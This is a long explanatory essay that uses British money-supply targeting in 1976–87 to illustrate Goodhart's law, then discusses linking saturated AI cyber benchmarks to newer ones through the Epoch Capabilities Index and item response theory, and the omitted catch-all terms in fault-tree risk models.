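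Some of the pattern Goodhart noticed could arise without any pressure to control the money supply. If a central bank compares five aggregates and picks the one with the best past fit, that fit will tend to be partly luck and to weaken later. The British breakdown of 1971–73 is also an awkward example of his law, because broad money wasn't yet a target. Fforde dates its use as an unpublished constraint on policy from after 1973.

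### Ten years of targets for £M3

Britain published its first money-supply target in 1976, during a currency crisis. In July, the finance minister, Denis Healey, announced a target of 12% growth for M3. In December, when Britain borrowed from the International Monetary Fund, he replaced it with a target of 9–13% for £M3, which leaves out deposits in foreign currency.

Hotson (2010), in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, disputes that these targets ever rested on a stable equation. He joined the Bank as a junior economist in the late 1970s and reports that colleagues had concluded in 1977 that no simple equation explained the demand for M3. In his view, the targets were mainly a way to restrain government spending. Growth in £M3 breaks down into government borrowing, sales of government debt, bank lending and flows from abroad, so a limit on £M3 put pressure on the government's deficit.

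In a 1986 lecture, *Financial change and broad money*, the governor of the Bank of England gave a different explanation, that the authorities had believed the relationship between money and nominal income was reasonably predictable. Fforde's account is consistent with both explanations. He describes the political uses of £M3 at length, but adds that new research, which took account of the 1971 reforms, may have encouraged the Conservative government of 1979 to keep the target.

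That government relied on £M3 more heavily. Its *Medium-Term Financial Strategy* of March 1980 set a range of 7–11% for £M3 growth in 1980–81 and promised to reduce growth to about 6% by 1983–84. In December the finance minister, Geoffrey Howe, told Parliament that £M3 had already grown by about 17% since February. An MP then asked, according to the official record of debates (Hansard 1980), whether inflation would reach a similar rate 18 to 30 months later. Inflation instead fell from a peak of 22% in May 1980 to below 10% in April 1982.

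In March 1981 Howe blamed special factors for the overshoot. He set the next range at 6–10%, measured from the level £M3 had actually reached, so the first year's excess no longer counted against the target (Hansard, 1981). By the governor's count, £M3 met only two of its six annual targets up to 1986, one of them after the government had raised the range. Hansard (1987) gives the result for the last target year.

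| Target year | Range for £M3 | Growth of £M3 | Retail price inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–81 | 7–11% | About 17% in the first nine months | 22% in May 1980 |
| 1981–82 | 6–10% | 13.7% during 1981 | Below 10% in April 1982 |
| 1986–87 | 11–15% | 19% | About 3% in October 1986 |

Officials did not follow the indicator when it conflicted with other evidence. In the summer of 1980 Britain was in a steep recession and the pound was very strong, which suggested that policy was already tight. Officials cut interest rates from 17% to 16% in July, to 14% in November and to 12% the following March, although £M3 was above its target range. If they had followed the target, they would have raised rates while unemployment was rising.

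In October 1985 the government said that forcing £M3 back into its range would require a tightening that other indicators didn't justify. It set no target for broad money in the 1987 Budget.

### How banks, companies and officials moved the number

£M3 failed partly because people could change it without changing much else. The "corset", a control that the Bank last imposed in 1978, penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. A bank could avoid the penalty by arranging for a company to borrow directly from an investor, with the bank as guarantor. The company still got its money and the investor still held a safe asset, but £M3 did not include the loan because no deposit was created.

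When the government abolished exchange controls in October 1979, banks could avoid the corset on a large scale by moving business abroad. The government ended the corset in June 1980, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *1981 budget*, and much of the business returned to the banks' British books.

The corset could make money growth look too low and then too high. Suppose deposits start at £100 billion and would grow by 10% a year without it. In the first year banks move £5 billion outside the definition of money, so recorded deposits grow by only 5%, to £105 billion. In the second year the £5 billion returns, and recorded deposits grow by about 15%, to £121 billion.

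The distortion in 1980 was fairly small. The money supply grew 17% in nine months, or about 23% a year. Howe put the underlying rate at about 20% after allowing for the corset, which was still almost twice the top of the target range.

Companies could also inflate £M3 by "round-tripping", in which they borrowed cheaply in one market and put the money in a bank deposit that paid more. According to Hansard, the Bank thought in 1985 that this hadn't been a major source of distortion.

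Officials also held down £M3 by selling the public more government debt than the government needed to finance its deficit, a practice known as overfunding. A saver who buys a government bond pays for it from a bank deposit, which reduces £M3. In effect, the authorities then used the proceeds to finance bank lending to companies, so credit didn't have to shrink. In the financial year 1984–85, overfunding reduced the growth of £M3 by £4.5 billion. £M3 still grew by £11.8 billion, and without overfunding it would have grown by about £16.3 billion if nothing else had changed. Overfunding therefore hid part of the overshoot, so it can't explain why £M3 exceeded its target.

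### Deregulation and new kinds of account

Other changes in banking had little to do with the target. Banks no longer faced direct controls and moved into home loans, and by mid-1982 they accounted for up to 40% of new mortgage lending. Household debt rose from around 40% of annual income in the late 1970s to almost 70% in 1986. When a bank makes a loan, it also creates a deposit, so this lending added to £M3.

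Banks also paid more for deposits. At the large London banks, accounts that paid no interest or were on the traditional seven-day terms fell from 71% of deposits in 1980 to 41% in 1985. A deposit with a good interest rate is worth holding as an investment, and holding money for that reason isn't a sign that the owner is about to spend it. Interest rates were also high relative to inflation, which made these deposits more attractive.

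As a result, velocity fell by an average of 4% a year after 1980, though it had risen for most of the period since the war. If money grows by 13% and velocity falls by 4%, nominal income grows by only about 8.5%. Companies and financial institutions accounted for all of the fall in the velocity of £M3. Individuals' bank deposits grew no faster than their incomes.

Evidence from other aggregates suggests that these changes did more damage than gaming. M4 includes building societies, so money that moves between them and the banks doesn't affect it. The Bank introduced M4 only in 1987, but its velocity, calculated for earlier years, had also been falling since 1980. M1 failed as an indicator although the government had hardly begun to target it. It became a target only in 1982, as part of a shared range. Research the Bank published in 1978 had found M1's relationships reasonably stable, but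 Hotson recalls that by 1982 a colleague considered the equations "useless for policy". He attributes this to structural changes such as interest on current accounts.

Evidence from other countries also supports Goodhart. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, from Australia's central bank, cites a 1985 comparison of developed countries by Andersen. In each country, the targeted aggregate was related to the economy differently from the untargeted ones. We would expect this if people respond to a target, but central banks didn't choose their targets at random, so the aggregates may have differed for other reasons.

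### The Lucas critique and the vanishing correlation

The Lucas critique, which the American mortgage lenders also illustrated, explains this failure more generally. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the coefficients in an economic model reflect how people behave under the policy in force when economists collect the data. The British equations of the 1960s related borrowing to interest rates at a time when lending limits kept some borrowers out. After the limits ended, people could borrow much more at the same interest rate.

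A correlation can also disappear while behaviour stays the same, because policy removes the variation that revealed it. Suppose inflation, in percent, always equals money growth minus 3, plus the effect of other influences such as oil prices. The table uses invented figures to compare four years in which money growth varies freely with four in which the central bank foresees the other influences and adjusts money growth to offset them.

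| Year | Other influences | Free money growth → inflation | Adjusted money growth → inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 4% → 2% | 7% → 5% |
| 2 | −1 | 8% → 4% | 9% → 5% |
| 3 | −1 | 12% → 8% | 9% → 5% |
| 4 | +1 | 16% → 14% | 7% → 5% |

In the free years the correlation between money growth and inflation is 0.98. In the adjusted years an extra point of money growth still adds a point of inflation, but money growth varies and inflation doesn't, so an economist who had only those data would conclude that money has no effect. A central bank that held money growth at 8% would also hide the link, because inflation would then vary only with the other influences.

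This probably explains little of what happened in Britain, because the authorities controlled £M3 too poorly to remove the variation in its growth. Annual growth ranged from 7.8% to 19% between 1979 and 1986, compared with 1.6% to 10.4% between 1964 and 1970.

### Four types of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation causes the relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The paper distinguishes four types, and each has a plausible British example.

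| Type | How the measure fails | British example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors | Officials favour an aggregate whose good past fit was partly luck |
| Extremal | Pursuing the measure leads to conditions in which the old relationship doesn't hold | At a record 17%, higher interest rates may have made struggling firms borrow more |
| Causal | The authority's own action breaks the link | Overfunding lowers £M3 without a matching fall in credit |
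| Adversarial | Other people act on the measure for their own ends | Banks move business outside the corset |

Deregulation doesn't fit well under any of these headings. The government abolished exchange controls because it favoured free markets and wanted to restrain the pound, not to meet its £M3 target, but the decision still made £M3 a less reliable indicator. An indicator's owner who watches only for gaming would miss this kind of change.

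### How long the repairs lasted

| Repair | Period |
|---|---|
| £M3 in place of M3 | December 1976 to March 1987, as the only target until 1982 |
| One range shared by three aggregates | 1982 to 1984 |
| A higher range for £M3 | 1986–87 |
| M0 as the only money target | From 1987 |
| Membership of the European exchange-rate mechanism | October 1990 to September 1992 |
| A target for inflation itself | Since the early 1990s |

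M0 seemed to behave much better than broad money. *Money Supply in July*, a Treasury note (Brook, 1987), gives first estimates of annual growth of 5.3% for M0, within its range of 2–6%, and 20–21% for M3 (the new name for £M3). M0 consists mostly of notes and coins, which people hold to spend. Hotson recalls that the Bank's most robust money equation was the one that predicted demand for banknotes for its printing works.

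But Fforde had already explained that a reliable link of this kind was of little use, because officials could control the number of notes only by controlling spending, which was the purpose of controlling money in the first place. Broad money at least offered some hope of advance warning. Statisticians have not published M3 since 1989, according to Hansard's *Economic indicators*, and M4 replaced it as the standard broad measure.

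A more refined repair is a Divisia index, which weights each type of money instead of just adding them up. The weights depend on how much interest people give up to hold money they can readily spend. Suppose a safe bond pays 10%, a savings deposit pays 8% and cash pays nothing. Each pound of cash then counts five times as much as a pound in the deposit, because its owner gives up 10% instead of 2%. If people hold £100 of each and the deposits grow by 20%, the simple total rises by 10% but the index rises by only about 3%. A Divisia index would therefore have discounted much of the growth in high-interest accounts. Its weakness is that a current account loses weight as soon as the bank starts paying interest on it, even if customers spend from it as before. The Bank of England publishes such an index, but no British government has made it a target.

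Inflation targets have lasted longest. Monetary Frameworks, a classification of countries' policies, describes the British targets as loose until 1996 and more formal from 1997, when the Bank gained control of interest rates. Britain mostly met them, with overshoots in 2011 and from late 2021 to 2023. An inflation target doesn't depend on how money growth translates into prices, and nobody can meet it by moving deposits outside the definition of money. Inflation responds to interest rates only after a long lag, so the Bank still needs indicators to forecast it, but it can replace an indicator that fails without giving up the target.

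### The monetarist reply

Monetarists, who regard money growth as the main cause of inflation, drew different conclusions. Brian Griffiths, an adviser to Margaret Thatcher, and the stockbroker Gordon Pepper suspected that officials had never tried hard enough to control the money supply. They wanted the Bank to control the reserves on which banks depend and let interest rates rise or fall as far as necessary. Goodhart replied that this would produce either control in appearance only or violent swings in interest rates. Britain never tried it, so the British experience could not show which side was right.

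Others defend the indicator over longer periods. The IEA (2016), a free-market think tank, describes the basic long-run relationship between money and inflation as widely accepted. Two British episodes support the view that fast money growth was a warning. The surge in money in 1971–74 came before inflation of 20% or more in 1975, though Fforde points out that energy prices and inflation-linked wages contributed a good deal. After £M3 grew by 19% in 1986–87, inflation climbed to almost 11% in 1990. The governor had argued in 1986 that a good part of the extra money reflected financial change and was less threatening than it looked, but he admitted that the amount was hard to measure.

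The years in between are harder for monetarists to explain. Hansard (1986) records that £M3 rose by 123% from May 1979 to March 1986, while inflation fell from over 20% to below 5%. Money growth of about 20% a year was followed by inflation of 20% or more in the 1970s, below 10% in 1982 and almost 11% in 1990. Someone who saw that growth rate could reasonably have worried about inflation, but couldn't have used it to predict the inflation rate.

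## The Epoch Capabilities Index: linking a new benchmark to a saturated one

Expert estimates take so long to collect that the owner of a score-to-harm table would rather not start again when a benchmark saturates. Linking is a way to keep the old estimates by putting scores from a harder benchmark on the old benchmark's scale. A model too capable for the old benchmark to measure then still gets a position on that scale.

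Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, links dozens of benchmarks at once. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, even if no two models took the same tests. The index works fairly well for following progress past the ceiling of any one benchmark. But a table of harm probabilities also needs expert estimates of how likely harm is at each score, and no expert has given one for scores above the saturated benchmark's ceiling.

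### Ability, difficulty and slope

A percentage score depends on the test as well as on whoever takes it. A student who gets 60% on a hard exam may know more than one who gets 80% on an easy exam. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, separates the two influences. It gives each test taker an ability and each question (or "item") a difficulty, both on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer is

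P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − d)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability, d is the question's difficulty and a is the slope. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. With a slope of 1, it rises to 73% for a test taker one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units and 98% at four. METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape, but METR sets a task's difficulty by how long people take, whereas item response theory estimates it from which test takers answer correctly.

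The curve flattens at both ends, so a very high or very low score gives only a rough estimate of ability. A commenter on the blog post *A benchmark is a sensor* notes that specialists in educational testing plot how precisely each question measures people at different ability levels. For a test of 100 equally difficult questions with a slope of 1, the standard error of the estimated ability is 1/√(100 × P × (1 − P)), where P is the fraction of questions answered correctly. This gives 0.2 units at a score of 50%, 0.46 at 95% and 1.0 at 99%.

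*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied this curve to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The slope then depends on how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index.

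| Model's position on the index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 167 | 85% | 99% |

The first three rows come from Epoch AI, and the last applies the same formula to 167, the value Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A model must gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A table based on a benchmark like WeirdML would therefore stay useful for longer, though it would separate similar models less sharply.

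### How overlapping scores fix the scale

We have to infer abilities and difficulties from scores, using models tested on two benchmarks to estimate how much harder one is than the other. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and a model scores 73% on the old one and 27% on the new one. Its ability is one unit above the old benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the new one's, so the new benchmark is two units harder. A second model, tested only on the new benchmark, scores 50%, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty. That is two units above the old benchmark's difficulty, so we would expect the model to score 88% there. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where puzzles can have ratings on the same scale as players.

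Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, including Cybench. These scores cover only about 19% of possible model-benchmark pairs. They kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, then fitted the abilities, difficulties and slopes to the scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. For example, adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

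The public index uses a more convenient scale, which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and has no maximum. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded the original paper and employed two of its authors, but Epoch AI runs the index independently.

### How well one number fits

Ho and colleagues' model explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. When they refitted the model 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time, the estimated rate of progress stayed close to 0.55 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. Ability on the index also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which the index doesn't use, while the median single benchmark explained 62%.

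They also looked for the kind of inflation that affected SWE-bench. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results AI companies publish than on those they don't publicise. At 0.55 units a year, that is between two and three months of progress. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it is small enough that combining many benchmarks may protect against inflated scores on any one of them.

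These checks mostly concern the middle of the scale, and two other findings matter more to someone whose benchmark has saturated. Ho and colleagues think the index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Most scores on these benchmarks lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where difficulty is hard to estimate. But the owner of a saturated table wants to adopt the newest benchmark, and if the index overestimates its difficulty, models that do well on it will be placed too high.

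The shape of the curve is also uncertain near the ceiling. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about equally well. The two shapes give similar abilities for a score of 60%. But for a score of 98%, an S-curve with a slope of 1 puts a model's ability 3.9 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while a line that is equally steep in the middle puts it only 1.9 units above. A good overall fit therefore doesn't show that the index gives the right ability for a nearly saturated score.

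### A separate index for cybersecurity

The general index is a poor replacement for Cybench in SaferAI's tables because almost none of its benchmarks concern cybersecurity. Epoch AI built its Cyber ECI by adding 34 cyber benchmarks and fitting them together with the others (*Domain-specific ECI*).

An early version, from June 2026, put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Many people had thought the two models were equal because, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview and others had relied on benchmarks that were close to saturated. Epoch AI considered Cybench and CyberGym essentially saturated by then. Newer benchmarks, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, revealed the gap,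 and linking a saturated benchmark to newer ones is meant to recover such differences.

Epoch AI treated 95% as a full score on CyberGym because about 5% of the tasks seemed to be described too vaguely to solve, and it suspected that this correction was too small. For ExploitGym it used 65%, because the benchmark's developers estimated that attackers could fully exploit only 60–70% of the flaws. The result did not depend on this choice as long as the ceiling was at least 50%. Epoch AI also used a revised CyberGym score for Claude Opus 4.6, 74% instead of 67%, which reduces Mythos Preview's lead on that benchmark from 16 points to 9.

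The Cyber ECI has two limits that matter for a risk table. First, Epoch AI scales every specialised index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the Cyber ECI can show a sudden jump by one model but not whether cyber skill is growing faster than other skills. Second, the benchmarks in the June version mostly measured how well models exploit known flaws. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code, and linking requires a harder test.

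### Five requirements for interchangeable scores

In a 1992 report on linking educational assessments, Robert Mislevy described four types of link between tests. Equating, the strictest, links two versions of a test built to the same specification, such as the spring and autumn sittings of an exam. Calibration puts tests of the same skill on one scale when they differ in difficulty or precision. Projection predicts one score from another, even if the tests measure different skills. Moderation, the loosest, treats scores as comparable because their distributions match or because judges have decided they are comparable.

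In 2000, Neil Dorans and Paul Holland listed five requirements for equating, and Michael Kolen and Robert Brennan's standard textbook discusses similar ones. AI benchmarks fail most of them, as a comparison of Cybench and CyberGym shows.

| Requirement | Do Cybench and CyberGym meet it? |
|---|---|
| Same construct: both tests measure the same skill | Only partly. Cybench consists of competition puzzles, and CyberGym asks models to reproduce flaws in real software |
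| Equal reliability: both are equally precise | No. At a score of 50%, sampling error is about 8 points with Cybench's 40 tasks and 1.3 points with CyberGym's 1,507 |
| Symmetry: converting a score and then converting it back gives the original score | Yes, if the owner uses a shared scale; no, if the owner uses ordinary regression |
| Indifference: it doesn't matter to a test taker which test it takes | No. A very capable model can show its full ability only on CyberGym |
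| Stability: the conversion is the same for every group of test takers | Doubtful, since developers' models have different strengths |

Regression fails the symmetry requirement because it pulls predictions towards the average. If scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.8, a model one standard deviation above average on the new test has a predicted score 0.8 standard deviations above average on the old one. Predicting the new test score back from that old test score gives 0.64 standard deviations above average, not the original 1.

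A developer that wants its model to look less dangerous has an incentive to use the saturated test, which can't place the model above the old ceiling. A regulator that would otherwise accept results from either test should therefore require the harder one for strong models.

Ho and colleagues' results are direct evidence that the relationship between two benchmarks varies by developer. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A conversion between these benchmarks based on Claude models would therefore be wrong for Gemini models. The problem may be smaller for Cybench and CyberGym because they are more alike, but even there we can expect calibration at best.

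### A link from three shared models

In the simplest kind of link, the owner fits a straight line through models that have taken both tests. Suppose three models have these abilities, estimated separately from each benchmark:

| Model | Ability on the new scale | Ability on the old scale |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5 | 0 |
| B | −0.7 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 |

From A to C, ability rises by 1.6 units on the new scale and 2 units on the old one, so the slope is 2 / 1.6 = 1.25. To turn A's −1.5 into 0, the owner has to add 1.875 after multiplying by the slope. The conversion is

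old ability = 1.25 × new ability + 1.875

This also gives the right values for B and C. A new model, D, has an ability of 1.3 on the new scale. Its converted ability is 1.25 × 1.3 + 1.875 = 3.5, which is 1.5 units above the most capable shared model.

The shared models must score below the ceiling and above the floor on both tests. Suppose the old benchmark can't register abilities above 1.5, so the owner records C at 1.5 instead of 2. The best-fitting line becomes flatter, and D's converted ability falls from 3.5 to 2.7, which understates the progress. If instead the new benchmark is too hard to register abilities below −1.0, the owner records A there at −1.0. The line becomes steeper, and D's converted ability rises to 4.1, which overstates the progress.

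Of the models whose Cybench scores were given earlier, only three also had a CyberGym score, and all three had solved at least 96% of the Cybench tasks. Linking the two benchmarks properly would require CyberGym results for weaker models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 55% on Cybench. The owner of a table should run these older models on the new benchmark while their developers still make them available.

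For the same purpose, Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. But it keeps all of a qualifying model's scores, including the saturated ones, and the scores within that range may come from benchmarks unrelated to the table's subject.

### How errors add up

A link also becomes less precise further from the models that set it. Suppose that each shared model's ability on the old scale has an error of 0.2 units. A straight-line fit then gives a standard error of 0.12 units for a model in the middle of the three, but 0.37 for D. The usual formula shows why:

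standard error = s × √(1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here s is the error for one model, n is the number of shared models, x is D's ability on the new scale, and x̄ is the average of the shared models' abilities xᵢ. The second term grows with the square of D's distance from that average. The owner can reduce this term by including more models, especially models with a wider range of ability.

The new benchmark will saturate too, and the owner will then have to link it to a third. ExploitBench, for example, was already close to saturation by November 2026. If four links each have an independent standard error of 0.37 units and slopes near 1, the combined standard error is √4 × 0.37 = 0.74 units. Errors in the same direction add up faster. If each new benchmark has leaked answers that make models look 0.2 units more able than they are, the total error after four links is 0.8 units.

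Epoch AI fits all its benchmarks together instead of linking them one after another, so many routes connect an old benchmark to a new one and errors can partly cancel. This works only where enough of the same models were tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic adapted the index for its safety evaluations of Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an entry in a public set of notes on AI. Another entry, *Epoch AI*, explains that Anthropic added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, to data on about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public dataset. Anthropic's values aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's because few scores connect the internal and external benchmarks.

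Because the index fits all the scores together, new data can change old values. Epoch AI warns that a model's position may shift slightly even if its own scores haven't changed, much as METR's horizons moved when METR changed its tasks. A table with rows such as "ECI 150" should therefore name the edition of the index, or the table's owner should recalculate every row's position when Epoch AI updates the index.

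### No estimates above the old ceiling

Suppose the link is perfect and D's ability on the old scale really is 3.5. The owner looks for 3.5 in the invented table from the first section, but the table only has rows for the three anchors, at abilities of 0, 1 and 2. For those rows, the experts put the probability that the attack step succeeds at 22%, 27% and 35%. The link shows how far D is above the top row, which a full score on Cybench could not. But many different curves pass through the experts' three estimates, so they don't determine the probability at 3.5.

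| What happens beyond the top row | Chance that the attack step succeeds with D | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|
| It stays flat, because something other than the AI model limits the attackers | 35% | $35 million |
| It keeps rising by 8 points per unit | 47% | $47 million |
| It rises faster and faster, by 11 points over the next unit and 14 over the one after | 53% | $53 million |

More benchmark data can't show which curve is right, because benchmark scores contain no information about attacks. An owner who needs a number immediately can extrapolate, but should report the whole range from 35% to 53% and say that it depends on an assumption. If the chance of success rises by 8 percentage points per unit, the link's standard error of 0.37 units adds about 3 percentage points of uncertainty, much less than the disagreement between the curves. In this example, the owner would learn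 more from asking experts again than from improving the link.

SaferAI may run into this problem too. Murray and colleagues currently assign one benchmark to each quantity in a risk model, and say this isn't enough when a quantity depends on a complex capability that several benchmarks measure better together. But if experts had to give an estimate for every combination of five anchors on one benchmark and five on another, they would give 25 estimates for each quantity instead of five. Murray and colleagues therefore plan to explore latent-variable models, which would combine several indicators into one measure of capability. A model like Epoch AI's would be an obvious candidate.

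An index like the Epoch Capabilities Index would make it easier to replace a saturated benchmark, but experts would struggle more to estimate harm from its scores. An expert can read a Cybench task and imagine what an attacker could do with a model that solves it, which is much harder for a model that scores 165 on an index. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty when they ask what tasks we should expect from a system that is two "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps" beyond today's best.

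It would be better to show experts tasks from the new benchmark and use the link only to place their answers on the common scale. It would also help to ask the new experts about one or two of the old anchors. If they say 45% for an anchor that the previous group put at 35%, the difference must come from the experts or from changes in attackers and defences, because the anchor describes the same capability as before. The owner would then have reason to revise the old rows as well.

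### One number for many skills

The most common objection to an index like Epoch AI's is that averaging may hide the skill that matters. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low value despite being very capable in its own field. This is a small error for someone tracking overall progress, but in a risk table that specialised skill could be the most important fact about the model, since an attacker needs only the dangerous skill.

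Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity and argue that it predicts most scores well. They also cite an Epoch AI analysis that found a second dimension in nearly the same data. That dimension separates models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives each model four abilities. It also adds human test takers and notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI. SaferAI's Cybench tables rank tasks by how long human teams took, so this finding is a reason to check that ranking against the order in which models solve the tasks.

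More dimensions make the index more realistic, but estimating each one requires enough models and benchmarks. The biology study by Ellison and colleagues, which also used item response theory, stayed within a single field instead. The Cyber ECI also covers one field, but it still combines different skills into one number. By June, Epoch AI was confident that Mythos Preview was a big advance in exploiting flaws, but unsure whether it was much better than earlier models at finding them.

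The evidence on finding flaws came from outside the benchmarks. The number of serious flaws on public record among 21 notable organisations was 262% above its 2025 level in May 2026, a month after some of them gained access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for such work, so some of the increase may be due to more searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, which is heavily audited software. An attack that requires both finding and exploiting a flaw needs a separate estimate for each step, and a cyber index based mostly on exploitation could mislead about how well a model finds flaws.

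### Models unlike those that set the link

A link can also fail because new models differ in kind from the ones used to establish it. Epoch AI's forecasts nearly failed this way. If Ho and colleagues had extended the trend from September 2024, they would have underestimated the following year's progress, probably because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

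A forecast can recover from such a change as new scores come in, but a link between benchmarks may not. Suppose older models gained equally on two benchmarks, while reasoning models gain twice as much on the new one as on the old one. A conversion based on the older models would then place reasoning models too high on the old scale. Normally the owner would check for this by running reasoning models on both benchmarks. But if those models all score close to 100% on the old one, the owner can't test the link on the models it is needed for.

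Epoch AI can reply that its index doesn't depend on any single pair of benchmarks, and that it refits the whole index as new models arrive. If a new type of model breaks the usual pattern, its scores on unsaturated benchmarks will be inconsistent with one another. That inconsistency is useful evidence about how the new benchmark relates to other current ones, but it doesn't show what the model would have scored on the old benchmark if it had included harder tasks.

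The owner can still check the link indirectly by fitting it twice, once with each of two groups of older models, such as those from different developers or those with and without reasoning. If D's converted ability is 3.5 with one group and 2.6 with the other, the link isn't stable, and the owner should treat both values as possible. If the two values agree, the link is more trustworthy, though it could still fail for the next type of model.

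## Fault trees with missing branches: the probability kept for unmeasured capabilities

Linking can extend a table beyond a saturated benchmark's ceiling, but it can't help with a dangerous capability that no benchmark measures. A risk modeller can allow for such capabilities by reserving some probability for causes of harm that the model doesn't list. This catch-all probability is the leak term that SaferAI set to zero. A better value is hard to estimate because people tend to overlook causes that aren't on the list they're given.

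### A car that won't start

A fault tree begins with a failure and branches into its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a tree for the event "a car fails to start". The full version had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many out of 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some saw a version without three of the named branches.

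Anyone who noticed the gaps should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". Students who saw the full tree assigned 7.8% of failures to that branch and a combined 39% to the starting system, ignition and vandalism. Students who saw a tree without those three should therefore have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put only 14%. About a sixth of the missing probability moved to that branch, and the rest went to the causes still listed. When the researchers removed the battery, fuel and engine branches instead, "all other problems" rose to 22.7%, though it should have reached 61.1%.

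Experienced garage mechanics did better than the students, but they still gave the catch-all only about half of what they should have. Asking people to think about what the tree left out only partly helped. People assigned more failures to a branch when it was split into two, but adding detail within the branches made little difference.

The study compared groups' estimates with one another, not with records of real breakdowns, so the full tree's percentages may also be wrong. But it does show that the estimate for "everything else" depends heavily on what the list contains. Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) later found the same pattern when they asked restaurant managers why a restaurant might fail.

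### Why unlisted causes get too little

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event itself. Each description calls up some amount of supporting evidence, s, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People think of less evidence for a vague description than for a list of the things it covers. Suppose the battery has a support of 4, the fuel system 3, and "all other problems" 1. The catch-all then gets a probability of 1/8, or 12.5%. If the tree also names the starting system, with a support of 3, and the ignition, with 2, the total support rises to 13. The two new branches and the catch-all now get 6/13, or 46%, although they cover the same problems the catch-all covered before. Brenner and Koehler later modelled how much each component contributes to the support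 for the whole.

Tversky and Koehler found that this effect is stronger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. Participants in the car experiment judged frequencies, so a risk modeller who asks experts for a probability may get an even lower figure for unlisted causes.

A more charitable explanation is that participants may have trusted whoever drew the tree to list the main causes, which would make a small catch-all sensible. Hirt and Castellan (1988) argued that participants may instead have stretched the remaining branches to cover the missing ones, for example by counting a faulty starter motor as a battery problem. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested these explanations by varying how credible the tree's cover story was, and by separately asking people to think of causes and to sort causes into branches. It found that the problem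 was mainly that people didn't think of the missing causes, and that unclear branches sometimes made it worse.

Support theory implies that people's probabilities for an event and for its opposite add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 100% and extended the theory to account for them. An organiser therefore can't correct experts' catch-all estimates by multiplying them all by a standard factor.

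### What a leak term of zero leaves out

SaferAI builds its risk models much like fault trees, starting from a harmful event and working back to the steps that produce it. In their method paper, Murray and colleagues explain that a modeller would normally include a leak term, which covers routes to harm missing from the model, but that they left it out for simplicity. They accept that the term matters and that their list of routes may be incomplete.

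Suppose a model contains two scenarios, with annual probabilities of 10% and 5%. If they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is

1 − (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.05) = 14.5%

A 5% leak adds another factor of 0.95 to the product and raises the result to 18.8%. The increase is less than 5 percentage points because an unlisted attack can happen in the same year as a listed one.

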